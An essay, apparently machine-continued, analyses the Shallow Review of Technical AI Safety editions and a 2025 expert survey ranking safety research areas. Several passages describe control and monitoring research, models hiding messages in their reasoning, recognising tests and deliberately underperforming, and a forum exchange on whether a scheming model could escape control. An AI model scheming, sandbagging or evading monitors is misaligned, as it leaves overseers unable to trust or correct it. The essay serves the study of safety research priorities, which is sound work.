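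The core problem labels are no more consistent. For one university group in the 2024 edition, the team wrote "we don't know how to determine an AGI's goals or values", which isn't on Dalrymple's list as the website gives it. The team had an hour or two for each entry, so consistent labels would be surprising. The labels are good enough for finding agendas that share an aim but too rough for ranking them.

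The critiques have a different weakness, which is that there are few of them. For the 2025 edition, the team followed links back from LessWrong posts, checked papers citing the work on Google Scholar, and searched by hand. It still warns that technical critiques are "somewhat rare" and that its coverage of them is "likely severely lacking". An entry may therefore have no critique because nobody has written one or because the team didn't find it.

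Agendas without critiques are mostly ones that have received little attention. In 2024 the team linked to a summary of critiques of interpretability by seven people or pairs. It found none for Simplex, for Atticus Geiger's work on causal abstraction or for EleutherAI's interpretability team, which it listed as having six people. Interpretability as a whole has more critiques because far more people have looked for its problems, not because its problems are worse than those of these small projects, which are part of it. A reader who prefers agendas without critiques will therefore end up preferring obscure ones.

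The links under "critiques" also vary in how much they matter. Some are arguments that an agenda won't make advanced AI safer. Others are research results that limit one technique, such as a paper under concept-based interpretability reporting that not all of a language model's features are linear. That result would be a serious problem for methods that assume linear features but hardly matters to the rest of the agenda. The team was unsure about some of its links. It described the only critique it listed for red-teaming in 2024 as "kinda" arguing against the unfaithfulness of written reasoning.

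The worst known mistake was in the 2025 entry on the "neglected approaches" of AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked ideas in alignment. A commenter from the company reported that the entry's three outputs had correct links but invented titles. The listed critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", didn't seem to exist, and its web address was an obvious placeholder. The commenter blamed a language model, supplied the company's actual outputs, and didn't know how many other entries had the same problem.

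The team had used a model to extract details from its links, which probably explains the titles. An invented critique is harder to reconcile with the team's statement that people wrote the whole review. The number of outputs was correct, so checking the counts could not have revealed the error. The critique's title was also plausible, because AE Studio looks for methods that make a system both safer and more capable, and a sceptic might well call that a mirage. A reader should open a critique before giving it any weight.

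### Promise in the text, doubt in the links

Most theories of change in the reviews describe what an agenda's own researchers hope for. Any doubts are usually behind a link, so someone who skims the 2025 edition will read roughly 70 hopeful accounts and very few doubts.

*Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)*, an entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), covers the filters and monitors that companies put around a model to block harmful use. Its theory of change is that developers can defend against "known and unknown attacks" by building "a bunch of scalable and hardened things" on top of an unsafe model. This assumes that the defences are scalable, which is the main thing a reader wants to know. More than 100 people work on the agenda, and its outputs include work on classifiers that survived thousands of hours of attacks by testers. The defences may therefore work well against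 people, but none of this is evidence about how they would perform against an attacker more capable than the people who built them.

According to the one-line summary of debate in the 2025 edition, it is easier, in the limit, to argue compellingly for true claims than for false ones. Hubinger had called this a very open question, so a newcomer who reads only the summary will mistake the central uncertainty for an accepted premise. The entry's theory of change is more careful, describing the agenda's aims as "necessary but probably not sufficient" for safe AGI.

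The style of an entry affects how promising the agenda looks. Iterative alignment had no spokesperson, so outsiders who doubted it wrote its theory of change and spelled out everything it assumes. The safeguards entry gives a simple theory of change and leaves several assumptions unstated: that the monitors understand what a stronger model is doing, that the model can't work out how to get past them, and that companies keep them switched on when they annoy customers. If the entry listed these assumptions, it would look about as doubtful as the one for iterative alignment.

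A few agendas include possible failure in their plans. Weak-to-strong generalization tries to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Its theory of change, in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), includes tracking whether the techniques fail as capabilities increase and measuring where the oversight breaks. This makes it easier to judge than the safeguards agenda, which is also labeled "Average Case". If the researchers carry out their plan, they will produce evidence about scalability even if the method doesn't scale.

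Doubts missing from one agenda's entry often appear under a rival agenda, as the reason for doing something else. According to the entry on models that anyone can download, users can easily remove safety training with a little further training, which is a doubt about iterative alignment. The entry on situational awareness notes that a model able to tell a test from real use might hide dangerous abilities, which is a concern for nearly every agenda that relies on testing. The entry on "high-actuation spaces", an attempt to describe an AI's goals without referring to the hardware it runs on, warns that interpretability tools won't transfer if later AI runs on something very different from today's chips.

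These doubts need checking too, since researchers have good reason to stress the problems that their own agenda would solve. How much the last doubt matters depends on how likely somebody is to build the first dangerous systems on unfamiliar hardware, which the entry doesn't estimate.

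## How the verdicts changed between editions

An agenda can look better or worse from one survey to the next because the reviewers changed their minds, the researchers changed what they do, or the reviewers moved the same work to a new heading. Readers can follow six agendas from the 2022 overview to the 2025 shallow review, the latest edition, and the reviewers almost never changed their minds about them.

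Larsen and Lifland wrote only the 2022 overview, and Gavin Leech began his own list a year later, so differences between 2022 and 2023 are never revisions. Larsen thought Anthropic's interpretability work wouldn't scale to AGI. Leech's 2023 entry on the same kind of work gives a hopeful theory of change and links to seven critiques. The entry is more hopeful because Leech described the agenda as its supporters see it and left others to judge it, not because Larsen had become more optimistic.

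The editions from 2023 on share only some of their authors. Leech compiled the first, a team of five wrote the second, and Arb Research divided about 70 agendas among its members for the third, so entries on the same agenda may have different writers. Some text is also carried over unchanged. All three editions use the same sentence to describe "mild optimisation", which means getting an AI to accept a good enough result instead of seeking the highest possible score. An unchanged entry is therefore weak evidence that anyone reconsidered it.

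| Agenda | 2022 overview | 2023 review | 2024 review | 2025 review | What changed after 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Anthropic's approach won't scale | "Ambitious", about 80 people | "Good-enough", over 100 people | "Pragmatic" (3 outputs) beside reverse engineering (33) and 12 other entries | Mostly the category |
| OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research | Doesn't get around deception | Superalignment, about 30 people | Automated alignment research, 10–50 people | No entry of its own | The activity, then the category |
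| Oversight of written reasoning | Clear progress, with large gaps | An Anthropic project | A different project, one person | Chain-of-thought monitoring, 17 outputs | The activity |
| Safety by design or construction | No such category | Part of theory | Only Conjecture's agenda | Three other agendas, 13 outputs | Mostly the category |
| Agent foundations and the learning-theoretic agenda | Good work, probably too slow | Learning-theoretic agenda, 2 people | Learning-theoretic agenda, 3 people; MIRI's team in the graveyard | 6 outputs for the learning-theoretic agenda, 10 for agent foundations | Mostly the category |
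| Evals | Larsen: useful if takeoff is slow. Lifland: very excited | About 63 people | Over 100 people | A top-level section, 183 outputs | The activity and the category |

The columns for 2023 and 2024 count people and the one for 2025 counts outputs, so the numbers don't form a series.

### Interpretability

The headings for interpretability research change from "ambitious" in 2023 to "good-enough" in 2024 and "pragmatic" in 2025, as if the field had become less ambitious each year. Leech defined the ambitious version as completely reconstructing, from the bottom up, the algorithms a model has learned. Researchers would find the circuits automatically, use them to work out whether the model would do anything bad, and delete or edit any model that would. A year later, the 2024 team wrote that most of this research wasn't aimed at a full reconstruction, only at formal models "principled enough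 to root out e.g. deception".

The researchers may not have changed their aims between editions. In 2023, Leech mentioned "nonambitious interpretability" as an example of work that a review of alignment alone would have to leave out. The 2024 heading describes that work better than the old one did. The 2024 entry also links to the same seven critiques, so the change probably wasn't a response to a new objection.

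One real change was the growth of sparse coding. In 2023 Leech listed its best-known result as a single output under ambitious interpretability. The 2024 team gave the technique its own entry and listed 10 to 50 people working on it. The 2025 edition lists more outputs for it than for any other interpretability entry.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* (2025) defines pragmatic interpretability as using lightweight tools on concrete safety problems and checking them on stand-in tasks, instead of reverse-engineering the whole model. The entry lists three of the 202 outputs in the interpretability section. In the adjacent entry, the goal of reverse engineering is still to recover a model's internal algorithm and confirm it by experiment, which is close to what Leech had called ambitious.

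The people he named in 2023 are now spread across both agendas. Arb Research lists Chris Olah and Leo Gao under reverse engineering, Neel Nanda under pragmatic interpretability, and Lee Sharkey under both. The pragmatic entry also names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so not everyone listed there does this work full time. Some researchers did turn to more modest goals, but anyone who reads only the three adjectives will think the whole field did.

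In 2023, Leech gave one opinion of his own, marked as low confidence, that the field "probably has its share of people by now". The estimated headcount rose from about 80 to more than 100 in 2024, and that year's team neither repeated nor withdrew the opinion.

### OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research

In 2023 the plan belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team. Leech estimated that the team had about 30 people and $100 million of computing power, a fifth of what OpenAI had secured. He thought the big companies were "betting the farm on scalable oversight", which means using AI to help people supervise AI. The bet assumed that capabilities wouldn't make huge jumps and that people could reverse any misgeneralisation.

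In the 2024 edition, the entry had a new title, "automated alignment research", and no longer covered just one company. It still named Leike first, although he had left OpenAI, and added Jacques Thibodeau, whom Leech had listed under a different agenda in 2023. It listed one output and no funding figure. The critiques came from the same seven people and groups and made the same arguments, although the original team and its resources were gone.

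In 2023 Leech wrote that recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge other AI systems, was "supposedly not dead" but instead one of the tools that Superalignment would build. The 2024 team kept the claim but replaced "Superalignment" with "OpenAI".

In 2025 the agenda has no entry of its own. Arb Research lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None", adds that Boaz Barak, a researcher there, offers personal views, and notes "No named successor to Superalignment". Research on using AI to align AI continues under other headings. One entry in the black-box section covers 12 outputs on using existing models to improve and align later ones, and a top-level section called "Make AI solve it" covers 25 more, including work on debate and weak-to-strong generalization. None of the reviewers returned to Larsen's objection that nearly all of OpenAI's plan concerned outer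 alignment.

### Oversight of written reasoning

One agenda, according to Leech, was to train models to write out their actual reasoning and then "give negative reward for dangerous-seeming reasoning", or get rid of models that engaged in it. In 2022 this was roughly one person's summer project, and in 2023 it was an Anthropic agenda.

The 2024 team moved Anthropic's agenda to the list of those without public outputs and added one from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project with nearly the opposite advice. The new agenda advises developers to leave the written reasoning unoptimised so that the model has no incentive to hide anything in it. One model does the thinking, a second turns the result into a presentable answer, and a third program rewords the thoughts in between to remove hidden messages. In the 2025 entry, chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on training that doesn't teach models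 to obscure their reasoning.

The reviewers recorded that researchers had reversed their position on whether to penalise bad reasoning. Work in this area also grew, from one person in 2024 to 17 outputs in 2025, probably because companies began to sell models that reason at length before they answer. The 2024 team dated this change to September 2024 and warned that the safety properties people attributed to language models "might be lost", because training had previously involved little reinforcement learning. At the time, models' reasoning was at least partly faithful.

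The target case also moved from pessimistic to average, but this probably reflects the change in how the team used the labels that year.

### Safety by design and safety by construction

These two headings have no agendas in common, though they sound like two names for one category. In 2023 Leech put several ambitious plans under "galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions", including Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture (about five people), a closely related plan for provably safe systems (perhaps one person), and Conjecture's plan to build AI that reasons in roughly human ways (about 11 people). Leech hoped the first two would merge.

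The agendas were merged in the 2024 edition as Guaranteed-Safe AI, with 10 to 50 people. The merger was more than a change in the survey's categories, since the outputs include a joint statement of the approach. But the 2024 team put this agenda in its section on control, and created "Safety by design" for work on "how to avoid using deep learning", where the only full entry was Conjecture's. Arb Research then defined "Safety by construction" as approaches that try to give assurances about a system's outputs "while still being scalable", and listed Guaranteed-Safe AI, Scientist AI and Steven Byrnes's agenda there, but not Conjecture's.

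Byrnes's theory of change has nearly the same wording in all three reviews, but his agenda moved from a section on getting AI to learn what people want to one on safety by construction. The funding figures for Guaranteed-Safe AI, "very roughly" £50 million in 2023 and more than $10 million in 2024, don't show a cut because they measure different things. Leech estimated the total resources for Dalrymple's plan, while the 2024 team gave a minimum that counted only money funders had announced for 2023 and 2024.

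### Agent foundations and the learning-theoretic agenda

The 2024 edition lists MIRI's agent foundations work in the graveyard, and the 2025 edition has a full entry on agent foundations with 10 outputs. The verdict changed because the 2024 listing covers one institute's programme, while the 2025 entry, by Arb Research, covers a subject that people study in many places. Arb Research says its agendas are now "less charisma-based and more about solution type". Work on the subject continued in 2024, when a small group called Dovetail, with two people and $60,000, was trying to turn ideas such as agency into theorems.

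The entry for Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism, changed the least. Leech estimated that two people were working on it in 2023, and the 2024 team estimated three. Each year the theory of change begins with fixing formal epistemology, the mathematics of how a reasoner should form beliefs. The 2023 and 2024 entries link to the same single critic.

MIRI was among the funders of Kosoy's agenda in 2023 but not in 2024. By then ARIA, a British government research agency, was supporting it indirectly by paying Kosoy for work on Guaranteed-Safe AI. Larsen had thought that theory like hers would probably not connect with deep learning in time. ARIA's support doesn't resolve that doubt, because Guaranteed-Safe AI, though more applied, has not yet connected with large neural networks either.

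Arb Research also quotes Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents. He says he and his colleagues drifted apart in their research for a decade, then had a season in which they seemed to have arrived at "a shared space". He is one participant describing his own circle, but if he is right, the agenda changed in a way that counts of people and papers wouldn't show.

ELK, which Larsen had ranked among the most promising agendas, changed more than any of these. In 2023 Leech still gave it as the main aim of the Alignment Research Center's theory team. The 2024 reviewers described the team's work as "mech interp plus formal verification". By 2025 the team's immediate goal was to predict a network's behaviour with a certified accuracy at least as good as running it on many sample inputs and counting the results. Arb Research has a separate interpretability entry on extracting latent knowledge,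 which lists nine outputs and names Paul Christiano. Larsen's 2022 opinion was about a reporter that could prevent deception, so it doesn't necessarily apply to either entry.

### Evals

Leech counted 13 people on the Alignment Research Center's evals team in 2023, about 50 elsewhere, and about $20 million in funding before new government programmes. He hoped that companies would see what their models could do, extrapolate and "eventually panic". Because he was writing a technical review, he left out evals meant to produce convincing measurements and case studies for regulators, though he thought they were arguably the most valuable work in the very short term.

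The 2024 edition no longer mentions panic and adds regulation as a reason for evals: "You can't regulate without them." It also describes evals as "arguably not itself safety work but a useful input". Both changes concern what counts as safety research, not how well the tests work.

Evals became a top-level section in 2025 because there was so much work on them, according to Arb Research. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) divides this work into narrower kinds, including 34 papers on general capabilities, 13 on autonomy and 11 on whether models understand their own situation. Counting red-teaming, the section has 183 outputs, more than a fifth of the whole review. Some of the growth comes from a wider search than before, but the 12 separate entries suggest that much of it is real.

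The reviewers had become more worried about whether the results mean anything, so the promotion doesn't indicate a better rating. In 2024 they predicted that alignment tests with public questions would end up in training data and "quickly stop meaning anything". In his 2025 editorial, Leech added the problems of models recognising tests, models deliberately underperforming, and testers failing to bring out what a model can do. He concluded that nobody knows how much these distort the results. This is the closest the reviewers came to changing their minds about any of the six agendas, but no target case or count reflects it.

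### New categories

The 2023 and 2024 reviews sorted research by its purpose, and their first two sections were "Understand existing models" and "Control the thing". Much of the research has both purposes, as the 2024 team observed of interpretability, which researchers often use to intervene in a model.

In 2025, Arb Research replaced the earlier categories with a split between black-box and white-box safety, explaining only that it wanted to accommodate shifts in the field. Leech had listed activation engineering twice, but the new split puts it only in the white-box section, whatever its purpose.

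The word "control" had also come to mean both "Control the thing", a broad section that contained iterative alignment and Byrnes's agenda, and AI control, one small agenda within that section. A newcomer who read that the field was turning to control could easily have looked at the wrong one. In 2025, control is a single entry in the black-box section, next to iterative alignment.

Many of the 2023 headings paired an agenda with its owner, such as "Redwood: control evaluations" and "OpenAI: Superalignment". Arb Research moved the companies into their own section at the top and named most other entries after methods or problems. It also created a section, with 62 outputs, for people who start from many interacting AI systems. Leech wrote that this was a large trend among newcomers. The people listed there include Andrew Critch, who argued in 2020 that such interactions were the most dangerous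 part of the problem.

The 2024 team had also renamed "prosaic alignment", the usual term for tuning models by their outputs, as "iterative alignment", because it thought a name should be one that the people it covers would accept. In 2023 Leech had given the agenda two separate fields, a list of assumptions that he attributed to the companies and a theory of change that was his best case for them. His theory of change was that developers can see and correct some kinds of overoptimisation, which might reduce the risk of misgeneralisation, "maybe a lot". The 2024 team dropped this and used the list of assumptions as the theory of change instead. It gave no reason, and may only have wanted a shorter entry, but a reader who compares the two editions will think that the reviewers had lost confidence in the agenda.

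### What the editorials add

The entries avoid judgements, so most of the reviewers' opinions about the field as a whole are in the editorials. In 2023 Leech predicted that no single agenda would solve alignment and that people would instead "throw together a dozen things which work in sub-AGIs and hope". His list included human feedback, steering a model's internals, restricting what models are for, confining them, careful choice of data and "passable" automated alignment research. Leech, who ended his prediction with "Who knows", also expected a safety culture to slow development a little.

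Leech had seen the active agendas change completely in the five years since he joined the field, and he suspected that only "a couple" of those on his list would last until 2028. Two years later, seven were still listed under the same names, including natural abstractions, causal abstractions and activation engineering. Both later teams started from the previous list, which made agendas more likely to stay on it, but they also removed agendas that had become inactive. The field seems to have become more stable than he expected.

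In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the reviewers wrote that they had noted "a turn towards control instead of alignment" the year before, and that it seemed to have continued. The closest passage in the 2023 editorial is the one about a dozen methods. The reviewers' own estimates hardly show a turn. They counted nine people working on control evaluations in 2024 and about ten the year before, with about a hundred times as many on iterative alignment. They may have meant that the companies' plans and the arguments on the forums had shifted, which headcounts would not measure.

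One commenter thought researchers were turning to control because they had lost hope of giving AI systems good values. The commenter called control unethical, and also unworkable because nobody can control a slave who wants to be free and is smarter than they are. It had failed even with the commenter's own toddler. The commenter argued that control seemed adequate only because current models weren't yet smarter than people.

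Another reader replied that control widens the safety margin. If a model is only just capable of scheming and escaping, people have a chance to catch it with control before a catastrophe. Control also lets people safely get useful work from somewhat stronger models than they otherwise could, and each increase in capability might speed up alignment research by more than the last.

The reply and the objection disagree less than they appear to, because the reply defends control for models near the point where they become dangerous and the objection is mainly about systems far beyond it. Neither estimates whether people could get enough alignment research done in between, which is what matters. The reply also doesn't show that the commenter is wrong about motives, since control could be useful even if many of the people who work on it had despaired of alignment.

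The 2025 review links, under the word "Gestalt", to a separate editorial that Leech presents as his own subjective impressions. He still thinks the world's actual strategy is to stack techniques that everyone admits are weak on their own, as he predicted in 2023. He now complains that the companies don't reveal which techniques they stack. Outsiders mostly test one method at a time, and can't find out whether the methods fail in the same cases.

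The value of using a dozen safeguards together depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one bad action in ten and their failures are independent, one bad action in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same actions, one in ten gets past, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Rating each agenda separately doesn't show which of these cases holds.

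Leech also says in the editorial that he used to think character training, which shapes the personality a model presents, was separate from alignment training and less important. By 2025 he was no longer sure, and the edition has a new entry for it. He thought the great safety discovery of the year was that bad behaviours are correlated in current models, and that this was good news on balance. He wanted to give a number for how much safer or more dangerous the year had made things, but said he couldn't.

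### The graveyard

Leech found in 2023 that there was no record of abandoned work, and the graveyard partly provides one. Most of its 2024 entries mark the end of a team, a name or an address, while the research is listed as ongoing elsewhere in the same edition.

| 2024 graveyard entry | What ended | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford | The institute, which closed in April 2024 | Research on causal models of agents, which had a group there |
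| MIRI agent foundations | The programme, as MIRI turned to governance | Some of the researchers' alignment work, elsewhere |
| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | The team | Apparently a company-wide oversight group, Mission Alignment |
| The name "OpenAI Superalignment Team" | The name | Automated alignment research |
| David Krueger's lab at Cambridge | Its time at Cambridge | His lab at Mila, in Montreal |
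| Research on interactions between language models by the Alignment of Complex Systems group | One project, with about four people in 2023 | The group's theory of agents made up of smaller agents |

The team also named 14 people under "Old-school OpenAI". Four of them appear under active agendas in the same edition: Leike under automated alignment research, Jacob Hilton with the Alignment Research Center, Richard Ngo for work on agents made of smaller agents, and Kokotajlo for the proposal on written reasoning. A fifth, Ryan Lowe, appears in the 2025 edition under aligning AI with human practices and institutions.

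The entries contain very little about why agendas ended, and none describes researchers testing an idea and finding that it failed. An agenda's inclusion in the graveyard therefore provides hardly any evidence about whether it would have scaled.

The dispute over Superalignment was partly about OpenAI. The commenter who wanted the whole team in the graveyard, not just its name, also cited Leike's claim that the company had not provided all the computing power it had promised, and had seen no new work from OpenAI towards an automated researcher. The reviewer thought OpenAI's Alignment Science team was continuing the work. A year later, Arb Research found no named successor at OpenAI, which supports the commenter's doubts about the company. It also found 37 outputs on using AI to align AI, which supports the reviewer's wider claim that others were still pursuing the agenda.

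## How a small team's ratings compare with a panel of specialists

The reviewers spent about an hour on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and about two hours on each in 2025, which left little time to reconsider anything between editions. By their own account, they specialise in almost none of the subjects they cover. The main alternative is to survey specialists, each of whom gives a quick opinion on the part of the field they know well.

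### Two hours or a hundred

In two hours, a reviewer can find out who works on an agenda and skim a few papers. Arb Research lists 17 outputs for chain-of-thought monitoring, so a reviewer who only read them would have had about seven minutes for each. Red-teaming has 57 outputs, or about two minutes each. At that speed, a reviewer has to take most of the theory of change from the agenda's own researchers, which helps explain why so many entries sound hopeful.

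A commenter on the 2023 review said that properly assessing someone else's alignment agenda takes something like 100 hours, based on having written about three opinionated takes of this kind. That was enough time to explain clearly why the commenter disagreed, but not to resolve the disagreement.

The 2025 edition covers about 70 agendas. At two hours each, that is 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. At 100 hours each, it is 7,000 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. Larsen and Lifland planned to spend about 75 hours on 24 groups. That is roughly three hours per group, much closer to the time spent on the shallow reviews than on the commenter's critiques.

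The field as a whole could spare the four person-years needed to critique every agenda carefully. By Transformer's estimate, roughly 600 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, so the critiques would take less than 1% of the field's work for a year. Finding people to write them would be difficult, because anyone able to do so usually has their own agenda to pursue. Critiques of only the ten agendas that matter most to a funder would take 1,000 hours, a little over half a year for one person.

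Another commenter on the 2023 review wanted a survey that would pick one way of looking at the field and describe every agenda by the assumptions it depends on. The commenter admitted that writing it would require a deep understanding of all the agendas, and that some would get much more coverage than others. A third reader agreed that this would be valuable and said they would have considered writing one, if only for their own reference, had the 2023 review not existed. Someone replied that the two kinds of review serve different purposes, which is true, but a quick survey may still discourage people from writing a slower one.

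### Funding and shared reading

Leech wrote the 2023 edition without funding and listed his ties in it. He often worked with the Alignment of Complex Systems group and with PIBBSS, a research organisation, and he had worked with the shard theory team. Lightspeed, a grant-maker, had given Arb an open-ended grant, and CHAI had once bought him a burrito. The review covers work by the Alignment of Complex Systems group, the shard theory team and CHAI, and it recommends Lightspeed to readers who want to make a large donation. None of this is alarming, and readers can allow for it because he disclosed it.

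Funding became a larger issue when Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2025 edition. Arb Research lists it under its new name as a funder of unlearning and of tools for aligning several AI systems, and under its old name as a funder of tests for weapons knowledge and situational awareness, so a reader who searches for only one name will undercount its grants. In 2024, Open Philanthropy was a funder in six of the twelve entries on understanding existing models.

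Nothing in the entries suggests that the funding made reviewers more lenient. It more likely affects which work gets listed, because a grant pays a team to publish papers and explain its aims, which makes the team easier for reviewers to find. A funder that uses the list to see what the field is doing will therefore partly see the results of its own past grants.

The reviewers' shared reading probably matters more than money. They search the same forums that many of the researchers write for, follow links from LessWrong to find critiques, and take their labels from Dalrymple and Ngo, who both belong to the community. If the forums overrate an agenda, reviewers who read them are likely to overrate it too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who learned about the agenda separately.

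### What outside readers can catch

The team's main safeguards are the ten friends who read the 2025 draft, the 50 researchers it asked to check the parts they knew best, and public comments. These catch factual errors well. After the 2023 edition, one researcher wrote that he had never received the $68,000 the review credited him with. Another reader pointed out that a comment by Soares, listed as a critique of Dalrymple's plan, was explicitly an attempt to summarise it. Leech had also written that it was unclear whether anyone was still doing much to advance reverse engineering. A former trainee of Neel Nanda replied that three of the four outputs from Nanda's latest trainees were reverse engineering.

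Each correction came from someone who happened to know the answer. Outsiders are much less likely to correct a judgement about whether an agenda will scale, partly because the entries rarely make one. Researchers also have much more reason to report a missing paper than to complain that the theory of change makes their work sound too promising. Even if all 50 researchers had spent an hour replying, the total time spent on the review would have risen only from about 140 hours to about 190.

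### The 2025 expert survey

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate research areas directly. O'Brien, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and his colleagues wanted to show funders where an extra dollar would reduce the most risk. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories, starting from an existing academic overview and revising it after talking to about 15 experts. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

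Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They could also answer "I don't know".

- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
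- Tractability: about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The score for an area is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability:

promise = importance × tractability

The highest possible score is 25. An area whose raters all agree with both statements gets 4 × 4 = 16. The survey leaves out the 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, so the ranking covers 76.

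| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether a model deceives, schemes, persuades people or understands its own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
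| 4 | Tools for overseeing AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why oversized networks still generalise | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | How training methods favour some solutions over others | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The geometry of the function that training minimises | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Practical tests and monitoring rank near the top, and the theory of deep learning ranks at the bottom. The formula gives an important but difficult area a similar score to a less important, easier one. Strict control over who can access a model's internals has an average importance of 4.75, the same as tests for deception, but it ranks 44th because its tractability is 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately, for funders with more money or patience. Most of them concern security, but the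 list also includes eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

The formula also leaves out harm done by the research itself, which Critch tried to include in his helpfulness score. One respondent worried that research on predicting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help people build more dangerous systems, and that this could cancel out the safety benefit.

### How much the ranking can bear

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, about ten each and about five per area. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all three gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its average importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise score to 19.13, level with tests of hacking ability in fourth place. The area with the most raters, detecting abilities that a model has hidden or that nobody has measured, had 16, so one extra 3 for importance would lower its promise score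 only from 18.59 to 18.25. The exact order near the top therefore means little, but the general preference for tests over theory is harder to dismiss because it rests on many areas.

The list of the 15 most promising areas contains a small mistake. It is supposed to include only areas that average at least 4 on both questions, but the areas ranked 11th and 12th average below 4 on tractability. Two areas that qualify, communication between AI agents and aligning AI with many people's differing values, are missing.

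The panel's makeup also affects the result. Of the 43 respondents who gave their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science, and only one worked mainly for a government. Too few people rated the areas in fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability for the survey to rank them. Critch rated accountability one of the two most helpful areas in 2020, but the survey can't show whether the panel would have agreed with him.

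The survey recruited mainly by inviting the people who had written the example papers for each area, then asked them to rate subjects they knew. This is a sensible way to get informed answers, but it means that many respondents were probably rating their own field, which can't be checked because the survey was anonymous. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. The survey presents this as good news for funders, but it would also be expected if most researchers think their own work is worth funding.

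Self-interest can't explain all the ratings, since the few people who rated the theory of deep learning gave it some of the lowest marks in the survey. But different people rated different areas, so a generous group can raise the ratings of a whole category. Every area in the category on interactions between AI agents ranked in the top 30, which the authors interpret as a sign of growing concern about such systems. No area in that category had more than seven raters, though, so about seven enthusiasts could have produced the same result.

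The specialists didn't spend long on each area either. The instructions estimated ten minutes for a category of three to seven areas, or about one and a half to three and a half minutes per area. At that rate, the whole panel spent at most about 30 hours on its ratings, compared with roughly 140 for the shallow review, and neither came near 100 hours per agenda. The panel's advantage is its members' years of research.

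### Newer panels

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* announces a more recent expert ranking in a neighbouring field. Irregular, an AI security company, wrote the paper with RAND and others, drawing on more than 20 experts from AI companies, industry, government and universities. The paper ranks priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness, so neither measure hides the other. The most cost-effective priorities are shared resources, ways of assessing security and practices for responding to incidents. The most important ones tend to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research. This fits the earlier survey, in which many security areas scored high on importance and low on what $10 million could achieve. The shallow reviews leave security out, so the new ranking adds to them but doesn't test their judgements.

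Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about 24 risks rather than about research areas. The experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for every risk, even if governments and companies take pragmatic steps to reduce the risk. The authors declare no competing interests for the core team but say that some panelists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. The results could help someone decide which problems deserve attention, but neither of these panels rates alignment agendas.

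### Where the two lists meet

The expert survey and the 2025 shallow review divide the field differently, so the matches below are approximate.

| Subject | 2025 shallow review | Expert survey, rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and control | Chain-of-thought monitoring, 17 outputs; AI control, 22 | Oversight of AI agents, 4th; control of untrusted models, 15th |
| Interpretability | Sparse coding, 44 outputs; reverse engineering, 33; pragmatic interpretability, 3 | Validating and applying methods, 13th; foundations, 55th; features and circuits, 60th |
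| Debate | 6 outputs | 32nd |
| Safety by proof | Guaranteed-Safe AI, 5 outputs, worst case | Verifiable and robust designs, 45th |

Monitoring ranks high on both lists. The nine people who rated oversight of AI agents also agreed closely, so its place near the top is one of the survey's more reliable results.

The panel's preferences on interpretability don't match what researchers mostly publish. The panel ranked checking and applying interpretability methods far above the search for features and circuits. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 77 outputs under sparse coding and reverse engineering, which are mostly that search. It lists three under pragmatic interpretability and 26 in total under monitoring concepts and steering, which also apply interpretability methods. The panel's ranking is weak grounds for moving people from one kind of work to the other, because the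 seven people who rated features and circuits disagreed sharply. Their importance ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on a five-point scale, so some must have thought the area very important and others hardly at all, with few near the average of 3.43.

Raters disagreed most about verifiable and robust designs, the area that includes Guaranteed-Safe AI. The 12 people who rated it gave it average scores of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability. Its rank of 45 makes it look mediocre rather than contested, and the shallow review's "worst case" label doesn't show the disagreement either. The survey puts the Scientist AI approach in this area too, while the shallow review lists it separately, so some raters may have had an agenda other than Guaranteed-Safe AI in mind.

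Ten people rated debate and gave it an average importance of 4.10. They thought solving its problems would matter a lot, but were less sure that $10 million would make much difference. The shallow review's entry is more useful for learning what those problems are, because it includes the claim that debate depends on, that true answers are easier to defend than false ones.

### What the scores leave out

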